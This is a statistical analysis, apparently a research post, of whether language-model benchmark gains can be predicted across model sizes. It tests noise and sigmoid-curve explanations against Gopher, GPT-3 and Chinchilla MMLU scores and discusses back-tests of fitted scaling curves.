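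### Kaarel's comment

Kaarel began with the simplest case, in which every task has the same midpoint and growth rate. All tasks then have the same first gain and the same second gain, so every dot on the plot is in the same place and the correlation is undefined (the formula divides zero by zero). To get around this, Kaarel imagined adding a tiny amount of noise and concluded that the correlation would be exactly 0.

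Kaarel's answer of 0 is correct only if the noise enters each gain separately, which would make it a random gain that persists in later scores. If the noise is instead an independent error in each score, the correlation is −1/2 however small the errors are, because all tasks truly improve at the same pace.

The slip matters little, because identical curves were only a preliminary case. Kaarel's doubts were about the full proposal, which draws midpoints and growth rates from normal distributions. For percentage scores, the correlation seemed to be positive for some ranges of midpoints and growth rates and negative for others, with negative values more likely. For logits, it seemed to be positive, if anything.

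These doubts were mostly justified. The easiest way to see why is to look at very steep curves and very shallow ones.

### Very steep curves

If a curve is steep enough, performance on the task jumps from its floor to its ceiling between two neighbouring models and hardly changes at any other step. Suppose every jump has the same height h, a share p₁ of the tasks jump between the small and medium models, and a share p₂ jump between the medium and large ones. The remaining tasks jumped earlier or will jump later.

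The first gain is h for a share p₁ of the tasks and 0 for the rest, so its average is p₁h and its variance is p₁(1−p₁)h². The second gain works the same way with p₂. No task jumps twice, so at least one of its two gains is always 0, and so is their product. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or −p₁p₂h². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

gain correlation = −√(p₁p₂ / ((1−p₁)(1−p₂)))

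On noiseless sigmoid curves, the correlation between successive gains is never positive, because a task that has just jumped can't jump again. Kaarel had the same idea in suggesting that a growth range in one place makes one elsewhere less likely. This effect produces a negative correlation without any regression to the mean.

But the effect is often small. If a tenth of the tasks jump at each step, the correlation is −0.11. If a quarter do, it is −0.33, and if half the tasks jump at the first step and the other half at the second, it is −1. If 5% jump at the first step and 40% at the second, as might happen when the second step is much longer, it is −0.19. Sixty independent tasks are too few to reliably distinguish the correlation from zero if at most a fifth of them jump at each step.

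For steep curves, this also answers the question Kaarel left open. Suppose the models are equally spaced, one step apart, and the midpoints follow a normal distribution centred on the medium model. The correlation is −0.52 if the midpoints have a standard deviation of one step, −0.15 if it is three steps, and −0.09 if it is five. A correlation near zero is therefore natural when tasks differ enormously in difficulty, because few of them jump at any given step.

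Variation in the jumps' heights brings the correlation even closer to zero. If heights vary independently of midpoints, with a standard deviation of half their average, the correlation in the example above goes from −0.33 to −0.25.

The formula fails when no task jumps at the first step. Then p₁ is 0, the first gain is the same for every task, and the correlation is undefined. One commenter who looked through Gopher's exam scores thought that all the tasks were stuck in "low level confusion" until the 280B model. If that is right, noiseless curves can't explain why the dots in Vance's plot were spread out horizontally. Something else, presumably noise, must have made the early gains differ.

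### Shallow curves

A very shallow curve is nearly straight over the range of the three models. Near its midpoint, a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1 is approximately

score ≈ 1/2 + k(x − m)/4

so the gain over a step of length d is about kd/4. The midpoint has dropped out. A task with twice the growth rate gains twice as much at the first step and twice as much at the second, and the gain correlation approaches +1 if growth rates differ between tasks.

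Vance expected to find this scenario, in which some tasks scale quickly and others slowly. Tasks follow sigmoid curves here too, so the claim that every task follows an S-curve is not enough to explain her result. The explanation also requires that the curves be steep compared with the distance between models, or that the growth rates hardly differ.

### Four tasks without noise

Four invented tasks show what happens between these extremes. Three models have scales of 0, 1 and 2. The tasks have midpoints of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each has a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and the same growth rate, measured here per step between models.

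A task with a growth rate of 8 per step climbs from 12% to 88% in half a step. The same climb takes about 1.3 steps at a growth rate of 3, and four steps at a growth rate of 1. The three invented PaLM tasks near the beginning of this report had a growth rate of 4 per tenfold increase in size, which is about 3.6 per step. Each cell in the table gives the first gain and then the second, in percentage points.

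| Midpoint | Growth rate 8 | Growth rate 3 | Growth rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8, 0.0 | 17.1, 1.0 | 19.5, 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 96.4, 1.8 | 63.5, 17.1 | 24.5, 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.8, 96.4 | 17.1, 63.5 | 19.5, 24.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.0, 1.8 | 1.0, 17.1 | 10.7, 19.5 |
| Gain correlation | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The steepest version's value is close to the −0.33 that the formula gives when a quarter of the tasks jump at each step. The values for the other two are close to zero, even though the scores contain no error.

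Making the curves even shallower doesn't make the correlation positive. At a growth rate of 0.1, it is −0.11 again, but the four tasks' gains then differ by less than 0.03 percentage points, so even a tiny measurement error would affect the correlation more than the curves do. In the shallow case, the correlation is positive only if the tasks' growth rates differ. Adding four tasks with the same midpoints but a growth rate of 0.5 to the four with a growth rate of 1 raises the correlation from −0.04 to 0.48.

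### Tasks that never move

The four midpoints were chosen so that every task shows at least some improvement across the three models. A real benchmark also contains tasks that are far too hard for all three models and tasks that all three have already mastered. One commenter gave tic-tac-toe as an example of the second kind, since the game is so simple that models can't keep getting better at it as they grow. The same commenter thought one of PaLM's BIG-bench tasks already looked saturated at 8B.

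A task whose score never changes has gains of 0 and 0, so its dot is at the bottom-left corner of the plot. All the other dots are above it, to the right of it, or both. Adding such tasks to the example changes the correlation as follows.

| Motionless tasks added | Growth rate 8 | Growth rate 3 | Growth rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 16 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

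The correlation between successive gains shrinks towards zero with steep curves, because few tasks are moving. It becomes positive with shallower curves and nearly reaches its maximum with the shallowest. Moving tasks gain at both steps and motionless tasks at neither, so the first gain shows whether a task is moving.

The bottom right of the table is a bit artificial. At a growth rate of 1, a task has to be five or six steps from its midpoint to be motionless, which is a factor of 100,000 or more if each step is tenfold. A few tasks may be motionless for other reasons, such as broken questions, but they are unlikely to outnumber the rest by four to one. At a growth rate of 8, a task only has to be one full step beyond the range of the models to be motionless, so a benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty will contain many such tasks.

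The noiseless explanation therefore works best if the curves are steep and their midpoints are widely scattered. Such curves give correlations near zero under a fairly wide range of conditions, without needing two effects to cancel. For moderate curves, the sign of the correlation depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. Kaarel was right that noiseless models can give either positive or negative correlations, so a correlation consistently near zero across several benchmarks is somewhat surprising unless the curves are steep.

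### Three states and ten paths

Another commenter simplified the argument for logistic curves from the long comment with the tic-tac-toe example. In this version, a model's performance on each task is on the floor, rising, or on the plateau at the top. The commenter assumed that nobody can predict how large a model must be to start improving or to reach the plateau, or how high the plateau is.

Models don't move backwards in this scheme, so a task can take ten paths through the small, medium and large models. The commenter judged what each path would contribute to the correlation.

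| Path from small to medium to large | The commenter's verdict |
|---|---|
| floor, floor, floor | slightly negative |
| floor, floor, rising | zero |
| floor, floor, plateau | zero |
| floor, rising, rising | positive |
| floor, rising, plateau | positive |
| rising, rising, rising | positive |
| rising, rising, plateau | positive |
| floor, plateau, plateau | zero |
| rising, plateau, plateau | zero |
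| plateau, plateau, plateau | slightly negative |

In every positive path, the medium model is in the rising state. If the climb takes more than a thousandfold increase in size, many tasks will be rising at the medium model and the correlation should be positive. If the climb usually takes less than a hundredfold increase, two neighbouring models will rarely both be rising, which removes three of the four positive paths and leaves one positive, two slightly negative and four zero. The commenter concluded that the total should be around zero or very slightly positive, as observed, and took this as a hint that abilities arrive suddenly.

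The commenter's conclusion about fast and slow climbs agrees with the steep and shallow limits, but the reasoning is flawed. Averaging a score for each path doesn't give the correlation across all tasks, because the number of tasks that take each path matters at least as much as which paths exist. Suppose 30 tasks go from floor to floor to plateau and 30 others go from floor to plateau to plateau. The commenter scores both paths as zero, but the first group has a small gain followed by a large one, the second has the opposite, and the correlation across all 60 tasks is −1. If only six tasks take each of these paths and the other 48 stay where they are, the correlation is −0.11.

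The one remaining positive path, from floor to rising to plateau, raises the overall correlation only because both gains of tasks on it tend to be larger than those of tasks that barely move. The two gains of a task on this path add up to the full height of its curve. Among such tasks of equal height, a larger first gain therefore means a smaller second one, and the correlation between the two gains is exactly −1.

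The slightly negative results come from regression to the mean at the floor and plateau of the curve, where the commenter expected scores to fluctuate randomly. This version of the explanation therefore combines sigmoid curves with measurement noise, which probably makes it more realistic.

This explanation also predicts that the pattern should appear when models are closer together in size. In the steepest version of the four-task example, the correlation was −0.32 with models at 0, 1 and 2. For the same tasks with models at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the correlation is almost exactly +1, because the task whose midpoint is 0.5 gains 38 points at each step while the other three barely change. In practice, smaller steps produce smaller gains, but the error in each score stays the same. If the steps are too small, noise dominates the gains and the correlation turns negative.

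### The logit objection

Everything so far concerns percentage scores. In logits, pure logistic curves make a much sharper prediction, and Vance's data contradict it.

For a curve that runs from 0 to 1, the logit of the score is simply k(x − m). Writing x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the scales of the three models:

first gain in logits = k(x₂ − x₁)

second gain in logits = k(x₃ − x₂)

The midpoint cancels, so each gain is the task's growth rate multiplied by the length of the step. A task with a high growth rate therefore has a large gain at both steps. If growth rates differ at all, the correlation is exactly +1, regardless of how steep the curves are or how widely their midpoints are scattered. If all tasks share one growth rate, the correlation is undefined, as in Kaarel's warm-up case.

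Vance converted Gopher's scores to logits and still found no correlation. When another commenter argued that the results were just many logistic curves with too few model sizes, she answered that using logits should have changed the result if saturation were the problem. She also doubted that ceilings mattered, because the highest score of any model on any task was 96%, few scores were above 90%, and the averages were between 25% and 75%.

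The most serious problem for the noiseless explanation is that the gains still showed no order after the logit transform. Under that explanation, percentage gains look random because the sigmoid curves have scattered midpoints. The logit removes the effect of the midpoints, so the order should have appeared, and a defender of sigmoid curves has to explain why it didn't.

One possibility, which Kaarel briefly considered, is that the curves are S-shaped but not logistic. The choice of formula matters because a small difference in score near the floor is a large difference in logit. Psychologists who model test answers sometimes replace the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. With suitable scaling, the two differ by at most about one percentage point, and nobody could tell them apart on a plot of benchmark scores. But where the logistic curve gives 0.25%, the cumulative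 normal curve gives about 0.02%. The logits of these scores are −6.0 and −8.5, a larger difference than between the logits of 50% and 90%.

### What a wrong floor does

Defenders of the sigmoid explanation can also reply that Vance used the wrong floor, so that her logits didn't straighten the curves.

Perception researchers have long faced this problem when they measure how often a person detects a faint light or sound as it gets stronger, and fit an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function. According to *Fitting the psychometric function*, they often estimate only some of the curve's parameters and set the others to default values, such as a floor of one divided by the number of options. They frequently don't check how well these defaults fit. Wrong defaults can bias the estimate they care about by an unknown amount. In the logit test, that estimate is the growth rate.

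For a four-option task with a ceiling of 100%, one can calculate the damage exactly. Write z for k(x − m). The score is 0.25 + 0.75 × eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), and its logit without any correction for the floor is:

ln((1 + 4eᶻ)/3)

Well above the midpoint, the logit is very nearly z + 0.29, a straight line with the right slope. Well below the midpoint, eᶻ is close to zero and the logit stays near ln(1/3), or −1.1, whatever the growth rate is. The straight line has become a curve that is flat at first and then rises, and a model on the flat part provides hardly any information about the growth rate.

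For example, two such tasks might both have a midpoint of 1.5 and be tested on the same three models, at scales 0, 1 and 2. The slow task has a growth rate of 2 and scores of 28.6%, 45.2% and 79.8%. The fast task has a growth rate of 4 and scores of 25.2%, 33.9% and 91.1%. The table gives their gains in logits under three ways of handling the floor. The third subtracts 14 points from every score before taking the logit, as Vance did for MMLU.

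| Treatment of the floor | Slow task, first and second gain | Fast task, first and second gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled with the true floor of 25% | 2.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| No correction | 0.7, 1.6 | 0.4, 3.0 |
| 14 points subtracted | 1.0, 1.4 | 0.7, 2.6 |

With the true floor, the fast task gains more than the slow task at both steps. Without a correction, it gains less at the first step and more at the second, which reverses the relationship between the first and second gains. The fast task's curve is steeper, so it stays closer to the floor until just before it rises. Subtracting 14 points doesn't undo the reversal.

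14% isn't a plausible floor for a four-option exam either. On a 100-question subject, pure guessing produces a score of 14% or lower about once in 200 tries, so at least one such score was likely among dozens of subjects and several small models. The subtraction may also bend the curve at the top, because a perfect score became 86% if Vance did nothing else before taking the logit.

The reply is therefore correct in principle, but how much it explains depends on where the tasks are on their curves. The four midpoints from the earlier example, each with growth rates of 2 and 4, give eight four-option tasks. Ignoring the floor lowers their logit correlation only from 1 to 0.83. Half of these tasks have midpoints below the medium model, and their growth rates are still clear. With only the midpoints of 1.5 and 2.5, the correlation falls to 0.60. With only the midpoint of 1.5, it is −1, as in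 the table, though the exact number means little because any two dots lie on a straight line. A wrong floor can destroy the prediction only if most tasks are still near the floor at the medium size.

Gopher's exam scores fit that description, since the models up to 7B were close to guessing. For these scores, the lack of a logit correlation is weak evidence against sigmoid curves. BIG-bench is more complicated because its tasks have different floors, so no single floor is right for all of them. Guessing gives about 33% on the questions about causes and correlations that Vance quoted, which have three possible answers, and about 0% on the sums, which are open-ended.

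PaLM is a better test, because more of its tasks were scoring above the floor by the medium size. One commenter thought its gains were positively correlated, especially in logits, which is the direction the sigmoid explanation predicts. Another rescaled PaLM's language-understanding scores and found only a slight improvement. That result is hard to interpret because the rescaling gave every task the same floor, nine-tenths of the lowest score in the data, but the correlation certainly wasn't near +1.

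Knowing the floor exactly doesn't fully solve the problem either. The small model's score on the fast task is less than 0.2 points above guessing. Setting the floor at 25.1% instead of 25% raises the task's first gain from 4.0 to 4.8 logits. No real test measures a score to a tenth of a point, so near the floor even the correct rescaling mostly magnifies noise.

### Low ceilings and mixed tasks

A wrong ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose an open-ended task has a floor of 0%, a growth rate of 4 and a midpoint of 0.5, but 40% of its questions are unanswerable, so its true ceiling is 60%. The three models score 7%, 53% and 60%. Both gains are 4.0 logits when the scores are rescaled with the true ceiling, but 2.7 and 0.3 logits when the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, which makes progress seem to have stalled.

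Vance's observation that few scores were above 90% doesn't rule this out, because a task can reach its own ceiling at 60%. The commenter who looked at individual curves found one probable case in PaLM's scores, apparently a task about debugging programs. The score jumped between the 8B and 62B models, then levelled off far below 100% and fell slightly at 540B. The commenter suspected that only about a third of the questions were solvable. But they saw no sign that any of Gopher's tasks had levelled off, so low ceilings probably didn't hide the correlation there.

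The commenter who had rescaled PaLM's scores also suggested that a task may consist of several sub-tasks, each with its own logistic curve. An exam might mix questions that need only a remembered fact with questions that need a calculation, and models might learn the first kind long before the second. The total score then rises, levels off and rises again. No choice of floor and ceiling turns such a curve into a straight line, and the prediction of +1 no longer applies to the whole task, even if it holds exactly for every sub-task.

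These replies defend the sigmoid explanation by making it more flexible, which also makes it harder to test. The commenter judged that every PaLM curve except the one for the debugging task looked consistent with part of a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because each curve had only three points, and a logistic curve with an adjustable floor, ceiling, midpoint and growth rate can pass exactly through any three rising scores. Only a falling score could have contradicted the explanation. To learn anything from three models, one has to fix the floor in advance from the number of answer options and look at tasks where scores have clearly risen above it.

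## Tests that separate the two, applied to Gopher's exam scores

Noise and scattered sigmoid curves can both produce a gain correlation near zero, so one plot of two successive gains can't show which is responsible. But changing the comparison should have different effects depending on the cause. In the table, noise means measurement noise, including luck in training.

| Test | Prediction from noise | Prediction from noiseless sigmoid curves |
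|---|---|---|
| Compare two gains that share no model | The correlation rises, because no error enters both gains | No systematic rise |
| Split each task's questions in half and use a different half for each gain | The correlation rises if luck with the questions was the cause | No change, because both halves follow the same curve |
| Train the medium model again with a new seed and use one copy for each gain | The correlation rises if luck in training was the cause | No change, because both copies get the same scores |
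| Compare with a model family trained elsewhere | The large gains are on different tasks | The large gains are on the same tasks, if the midpoint depends mainly on the task |
| Add model sizes and fit a curve to each task | Scores scatter around the curve by at least the binomial error, and some fall | Scores lie on the curve and never fall |

### Tests that need new data

Splitting the questions keeps the medium model's lucky guesses on one half from affecting its score on the other, so they no longer push the two gains in opposite directions. But each score is then based on half as many questions, which doubles the variance of its error. If the true gains are the same at both steps, the correlation changes from (V − σ²)/(V + 2σ²) to V/(V + 4σ²), where V is again the variance of the true gains and σ² that of the error in a full score. Splitting also requires each model's answer to every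 question, and developers usually publish only a percentage for each task.

If V equals σ², the ordinary correlation is 0 and the split correlation is +0.20. If progress moves like a share price and all tasks have the same average pace, V and the split correlation are both 0. So the test can show whether an ordinary correlation of 0 comes from signal and noise cancelling out or from a lack of signal.

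A lopsided answer key, like the one for MMLU's college chemistry exam, would spoil this test, because a medium-sized model that tends to pick the most common letter will probably score too high on both halves. The split also doesn't remove luck in training, because a model that happened to turn out well at chemistry will do well on both halves.

To remove the effect of luck in training, someone has to train the medium model twice, then use one copy's score as the end of the first gain and the other's as the start of the second. The second copy would need only about a fortieth of the computation used to train the full Gopher model, because the 7.1B version has about a fortieth of the parameters and was trained on the same amount of text.

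Checking whether a logistic curve fits the scores takes at least five model sizes, because the curve has four adjustable parameters. The test is to divide each score's distance from the curve by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If the curve is right and the only error is luck with the questions, the total will be about equal to the number of scores minus the number of fitted parameters. A much larger total means either that the curve has the wrong shape or that there is another source of error.

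### The scores

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher and five smaller versions of it in *Scaling Language Models*. They trained all six on 300 billion tokens and published scores on each of the 57 MMLU subjects for the four models with 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The overall scores, in the same order, were 25.7%, 27.3%, 29.5% and 60.0%.

Each prompt contained five solved examples before the question, and the model's answer was the letter to which it assigned the highest probability. The scores therefore contain no noise from random sampling of the output, but they still reflect luck with the questions, luck in training and any bias toward particular letters.

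The gain correlations below, like the other calculations in this section, are new. They use the scores that Rae and colleagues published for all 57 subjects. The ranges are 95% margins that treat the subjects as independent.

| First gain | Second gain | Shared model | Gain correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417M to 1.4B | 1.4B to 7.1B | 1.4B | −0.65 | −0.78 to −0.47 |
| 1.4B to 7.1B | 7.1B to 280B | 7.1B | −0.12 | −0.37 to 0.14 |
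| 417M to 7.1B | 7.1B to 280B | 7.1B | −0.04 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| 417M to 1.4B | 7.1B to 280B | none | +0.11 | −0.15 to 0.36 |

These agree with what Vance and Tamay reported in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*.

### The small models are mostly noise

The reversal among the small models is visible without a formula. Between the 417M and 1.4B models, 21 subjects lost points. At the next step, 19 of them gained points, and the 21 subjects gained 9.0 points on average. Another 35 subjects gained points at the first step, but 17 of them then lost points, and the 35 subjects lost 0.6 points on average.

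Noiseless sigmoid curves can't produce this pattern, because they never fall. Of the 114 score changes at the two small steps, 39 were decreases.

Luck with the questions doesn't explain all the variation between subjects either. If a model were equally good at every subject, its scores would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. That figure comes from the binomial formula for scores this close to guessing, after allowing for the different number of questions in each subject. The actual standard deviations were 4.5 points for the 417M model, 5.0 for the 1.4B model and 5.3 for the 7.1B model.

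Real differences in difficulty could also widen the spread, but then subjects on which one model scored high should have had high scores from the next model too. The correlation between the scores of the 417M and 1.4B models was 0.09, and between those of the 1.4B and 7.1B models it was −0.07. The correlation between the 417M and 7.1B models was slightly higher, at 0.26, but most of this came from one subject, high-school statistics. Without that subject it was 0.11.

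On the high-school statistics exam, the three small models scored 38.4%, 25.5% and 47.2%, and the full Gopher scored 50.0%. Taken at face value, the 7.1B model was nearly as good at statistics as a model about forty times its size, even though a smaller model did no better than chance. The exam has 216 questions, so 47.2% is more than seven standard errors above chance.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored only 30.9% on the same exam. It beat the 7.1B version of Gopher on 52 of the 57 subjects, but not on this one or on college chemistry, where many of the correct answers are D.

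I think the 47.2% is more likely to come from a preference for an answer letter that is often correct in that exam than from knowledge of statistics, but the published scores don't show which letters the models picked.

The opposite happened in an exam on human ageing, where the 1.4B model scored 12.1%. With 223 questions, that is more than four standard errors below chance. A model can score that far below chance if it tends to pick a letter that is rarely correct, but not just because it lacks knowledge.

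These two exams make the negative correlation stronger, but it doesn't depend on them. Without them it is −0.57 instead of −0.65.

Subtracting each model's average and each subject's average from the small models' scores gives an estimate of the total error, including letter preferences and luck in training. This error is about 4.7 points per score, and its variance is almost twice what luck with the questions would cause. The estimate includes any real differences between subjects in how fast the three small models improved, so 4.7 may be a little too high. But the strong reversal between the steps suggests that such differences were small.

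### Why noise is hard to see at the large step

Vance was right that noise lowers the correlation between successive gains. But her main Gopher plot used the gain from 7.1B to 280B, and a noisy 7.1B score affects that correlation only slightly.

The size of the effect is σ² divided by the product of the two gains' standard deviations. The standard deviation was 6.0 points for the gains from 417M to 7.1B. It was 15.9 points for the gains from 7.1B to 280B, because some subjects' scores hardly changed while others rose by more than 50 points.

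With an error of 3.5 points, the predicted correlation is −3.5²/(6.0 × 15.9), or −0.13. If the second gains had also varied by only 6.0 points, the same error would have given −0.34.

The table compares the measured correlations with predictions that assume the true gains at the two steps are unrelated. One column of predictions includes only the error from luck with the questions, while the other uses the total error of 4.7 points.

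| Gains compared | Predicted from question luck | Predicted from total error | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417M to 1.4B, and 1.4B to 7.1B | −0.24 | −0.46 | −0.65 |
| 1.4B to 7.1B, and 7.1B to 280B | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| 417M to 7.1B, and 7.1B to 280B | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 417M to 1.4B, and 7.1B to 280B | 0 | 0 | +0.11 |

The first row isn't an independent check, because the total error came from the same small-model scores. The measured value is somewhat more negative than the prediction, perhaps because the 1.4B model had a few extreme scores like the one in human ageing.

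The rows with the large step matter more for Vance's argument. With 57 subjects, the margin of error around zero is about ±0.26, and all the predictions for the large step fall within it. An 80% chance of distinguishing −0.13 from zero would require about 460 independent tasks. Vance's simulation made zero look unusual because it understated how much larger and more varied one step can be than the other.

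The sign of the measured correlation also depends on two of the 57 subjects, so it is not a sound basis for a theory. On machine learning and high-school statistics, the 7.1B model did surprisingly well and the full Gopher improved by less than 3 points. Leaving out these two subjects changes the correlation from −0.04 to +0.05.

### Gains that share no model

The comparison in the last row was supposed to be the cleanest test, because no model's error affects both gains. Removing the shared 7.1B model raised the correlation from −0.12 to +0.11, as we would expect if noise were the cause. But the uncertainty in that difference is about as large as the difference, so this is weak evidence.

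A more basic problem is that the first gain, from 417M to 1.4B, contains almost no information about real differences between subjects. Independent errors of 4.7 points in the two scores would give these gains a variance of about 45. Their actual variance was 41, so error alone could account for all of it. Even if a tenth of the variance came from real differences, and those differences predicted the later gains perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.3.

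We should therefore expect a correlation near zero here whether or not the large gains followed any order. Noise hides the relationship by making the early gains useless as predictors, so it doesn't have to cancel a positive correlation exactly. This is a better version of the noise explanation than the one Vance rejected.

The same problem affects forecasts from the scores themselves. The 7.1B model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with Gopher's, so they explained 7% of the variation in Gopher's scores. One of Vance's commenters got the same figure from a similar regression.

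### GPT-3 and Gopher agree on which subjects are hard

If the small models' scores can't predict the large gains, the gains may have been random. One way to test this is to compare Gopher with another company's model, GPT-3. If the gains came from luck in Gopher's training, they shouldn't help predict which subjects GPT-3 is good at.

Rae and colleagues' results table lists the best earlier language-model score for each subject without naming the model, but they identify it as GPT-3 in their discussion of MMLU. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper about a later family of models, lists scores for GPT-3 that match those in the table to within a point on many subjects.

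Across all 57 subjects, GPT-3's scores have a correlation of +0.88 with Gopher's scores and +0.82 with Gopher's gains from 7.1B to 280B. The second correlation is more relevant to Vance's question because she was trying to predict the gains.

The subjects at the two ends of GPT-3's range show how close the agreement is.

| Subject | GPT-3's score | Gopher's gain, 7.1B to 280B |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 68.9% | 43.0 |
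| High-school psychology | 60.6% | 50.4 |
| Miscellaneous | 60.0% | 45.4 |
| Marketing | 59.8% | 55.9 |
| High-school government and politics | 57.5% | 45.0 |
| High-school mathematics | 28.1% | 0.7 |
| High-school physics | 27.7% | 6.0 |
| College physics | 27.5% | 13.7 |
| Moral scenarios | 26.1% | 16.1 |
| College chemistry | 26.0% | 14.0 |

Predicting the average gain for every subject at the large step gives a typical error of 15.9 points. A straight line based on each subject's gain from 417M to 7.1B leaves the error at 15.9, while a line based on GPT-3's scores reduces it to 9.1. The errors were measured on the same subjects used to fit the lines, so a real forecast would do slightly worse, but the difference between the two predictors is far too large for that to matter.

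So the large gains had an order, but Vance's method couldn't detect it because all the Gopher models below 280B scored near the floor. She had expected some tasks to be easy and others hard, and for these exams she was right.

Part of the agreement between GPT-3's scores and Gopher's gains comes from the difference between knowledge and maths exams. Rae and colleagues observed that larger models improved most on subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine, history and politics, and seemed to improve little on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. But the correlation is still +0.78 after removing the six MMLU subjects that they classified as maths, which include formal logic and accounting.

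There are also clear exceptions. GPT-3 scored 39.9% on medical genetics, below its average, but Gopher gained 45 points there and reached 69%. On virology, GPT-3 scored a respectable 45.1%, but Gopher reached only 47.0%. Some of these differences are probably noise, and others may reflect different training text or a subject's ceiling, but we can't tell which from one score per large model.

### What the agreement can't show

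GPT-3 and Gopher took the same exams. If an exam happened to contain unusually easy questions, both models would have scored too high, and their similar scores would look like evidence that both were good at the subject.

The binomial formula gives a variance of about 13 for Gopher's luck with the questions, while its scores had a variance of 271 across subjects. Even if the two models shared all their luck, it would account for less than a tenth of the covariance between their scores. Without it, the correlation would still be about 0.80.

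This calculation covers only the luck of which questions were drawn. If a subject's answer key has many errors, both models will lose points for correct answers. The agreement between their scores then shows that the exam is hard to score well on, without showing that the subject is hard to learn. A forecaster may not mind, because the next model will face the same faulty exam.

The similarity of the two models' training text is a bigger problem. Gopher and GPT-3 were both trained mostly on web pages and books. Web pages discuss American politics much more often than abstract algebra, so both models may have had more practice with politics. The order of the subjects could therefore depend partly on what the internet contains. A model trained mostly on mathematics papers might produce a different order, in which case a midpoint measured on Gopher would depend on the training text as well as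 the subject.

The agreement counts strongly against luck in a single training run as the main cause of the large gains. It also counts against a version of the share-price comparison in which each family of models takes its own random path. The agreement would be expected if the random gains belonged to the tasks, so that every family got the same ones. But those gains would not be random to anyone who had seen another company's results.

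Sigmoid curves with different midpoints fit the agreement well, since both large models should score high on a subject with a low midpoint. But the agreement is weak evidence about the shape of the curves, because Gopher has no version between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. If accuracy on a subject rose from 30% to 75% between those sizes, it could have jumped at 20 billion parameters, jumped at 200 billion or risen steadily all the way, and the published scores would be the same.

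GPT-3's size falls within that gap, but its scores can't be used as a fifth point on Gopher's curve. Its developers used different text and training methods, so some of the difference between the two models has nothing to do with size. GPT-3's scores can show whether subjects keep their order across model families, but not how steeply Gopher would have improved within the gap.

### A second test with larger models

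Chinchilla, the smaller but better-trained successor to Gopher, makes it possible to repeat the test of shared models with scores well above the floor. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, it did better than Gopher on most MMLU subjects, the same on two, and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

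*LLaMA* lists the subject scores of both Gopher and Chinchilla. The correlation between Gopher's gain from 7.1B to 280B and the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla is +0.21. Any error in Gopher's 280B score raises one gain and lowers the other, which should lower the correlation by up to 0.16 if luck with the questions is the only error.

Measuring the first gain from Gopher's 7.1B version to GPT-3, instead of to Gopher, removes this problem. The second gain still runs from Gopher to Chinchilla. The first gain is now artificial, because the models come from different families, but GPT-3 agrees closely enough with Gopher to be a reasonable stand-in. The correlation is again +0.21.

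If Gopher's scores were noisy, the correlation should have risen, but it did not. This would be evidence against noise if the measurement were more precise, but the margin of error is about 0.25 either way. GPT-3's scores also contain errors, which weaken the correlation and could hide a small rise.

The gains from Gopher to Chinchilla are a poor target for any forecast because they differ so little between subjects. They average 7.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Luck with the questions would alone produce a standard deviation of about 4.9 points if the two models' errors were independent. Both models answered the same questions, so luck probably contributes less than that, and Wang's results for paired differences suggest about 3.5 points.

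On that estimate, about half the variance of these gains comes from luck with the questions. Even a perfect forecast of the true gains would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured ones, and less if luck in training added more error. In Vance's plots of the small and large Gopher models, the first gain is noisy and the second is orderly. In the comparison with Chinchilla, the second gain is noisy, so even someone who knew exactly how hard each subject was would have had trouble predicting it.

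## How well fitted curves predict held-out models

For Gopher's exam scores, a subject's last gain was useless for predicting its next one because the smaller models were close to guessing. With scores from many models, a forecaster can instead fit a curve to all of a task's scores and extend it to larger models. Researchers back-test this method by fitting the curve to the smaller models only and checking its predictions against the larger ones.

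### A back-test with 36 model sizes

A year after Vance's post, David Owen ran such a test in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The test covers BIG-bench and MMLU scores from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of training computation.

The study first uses a scaling law to convert each model's number of parameters and amount of training text into an expected loss, the average error in predicting text. This puts models trained in different ways on one axis. Chinchilla, for example, has a lower expected loss than the larger Gopher, so it counts as more advanced. The study expresses this loss as "scaled compute", the computation that would reach the same loss if divided ideally between parameters and text. It then fits a curve of benchmark score against loss. The curves have few parameters because a task typically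 has only tens of data points.

An S-shaped curve predicted average scores on a whole benchmark one order of magnitude ahead with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error grew gradually as the curve predicted further ahead. The method needed scores that had already begun to rise, because the scores of poorly performing models gave little indication of a steep increase to come.

Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors. Multiple-choice tasks were especially difficult, possibly in part because of the problems with answer letters and formats described earlier. The curves still did clearly better than chance, and better than guessing each task's average score.

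But that last baseline is fairly easy to beat, because it doesn't account for larger models usually scoring higher on almost everything. A stricter baseline would add the average gain across all tasks. Vance's R² uses this stricter baseline, so the study's success with single tasks doesn't directly contradict her result.

### Why a few models are not enough

According to Epoch AI, earlier analyses found no predictability because they looked at only a few models, while a longer series shows real but imperfect predictability.

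Suppose a task's curve is a straight line on a suitable scale, such as logits, and every score has an independent error of the same size. With two models one order of magnitude apart, the forecast for the next order of magnitude is twice the second score minus the first. Its error is √5, or about 2.2, times the error in a single score. Ten models within the same range reduce the forecast error only to 1.5 times the error in a single score, while 29 models spread evenly over four orders of magnitude reduce it to 0.5 times.

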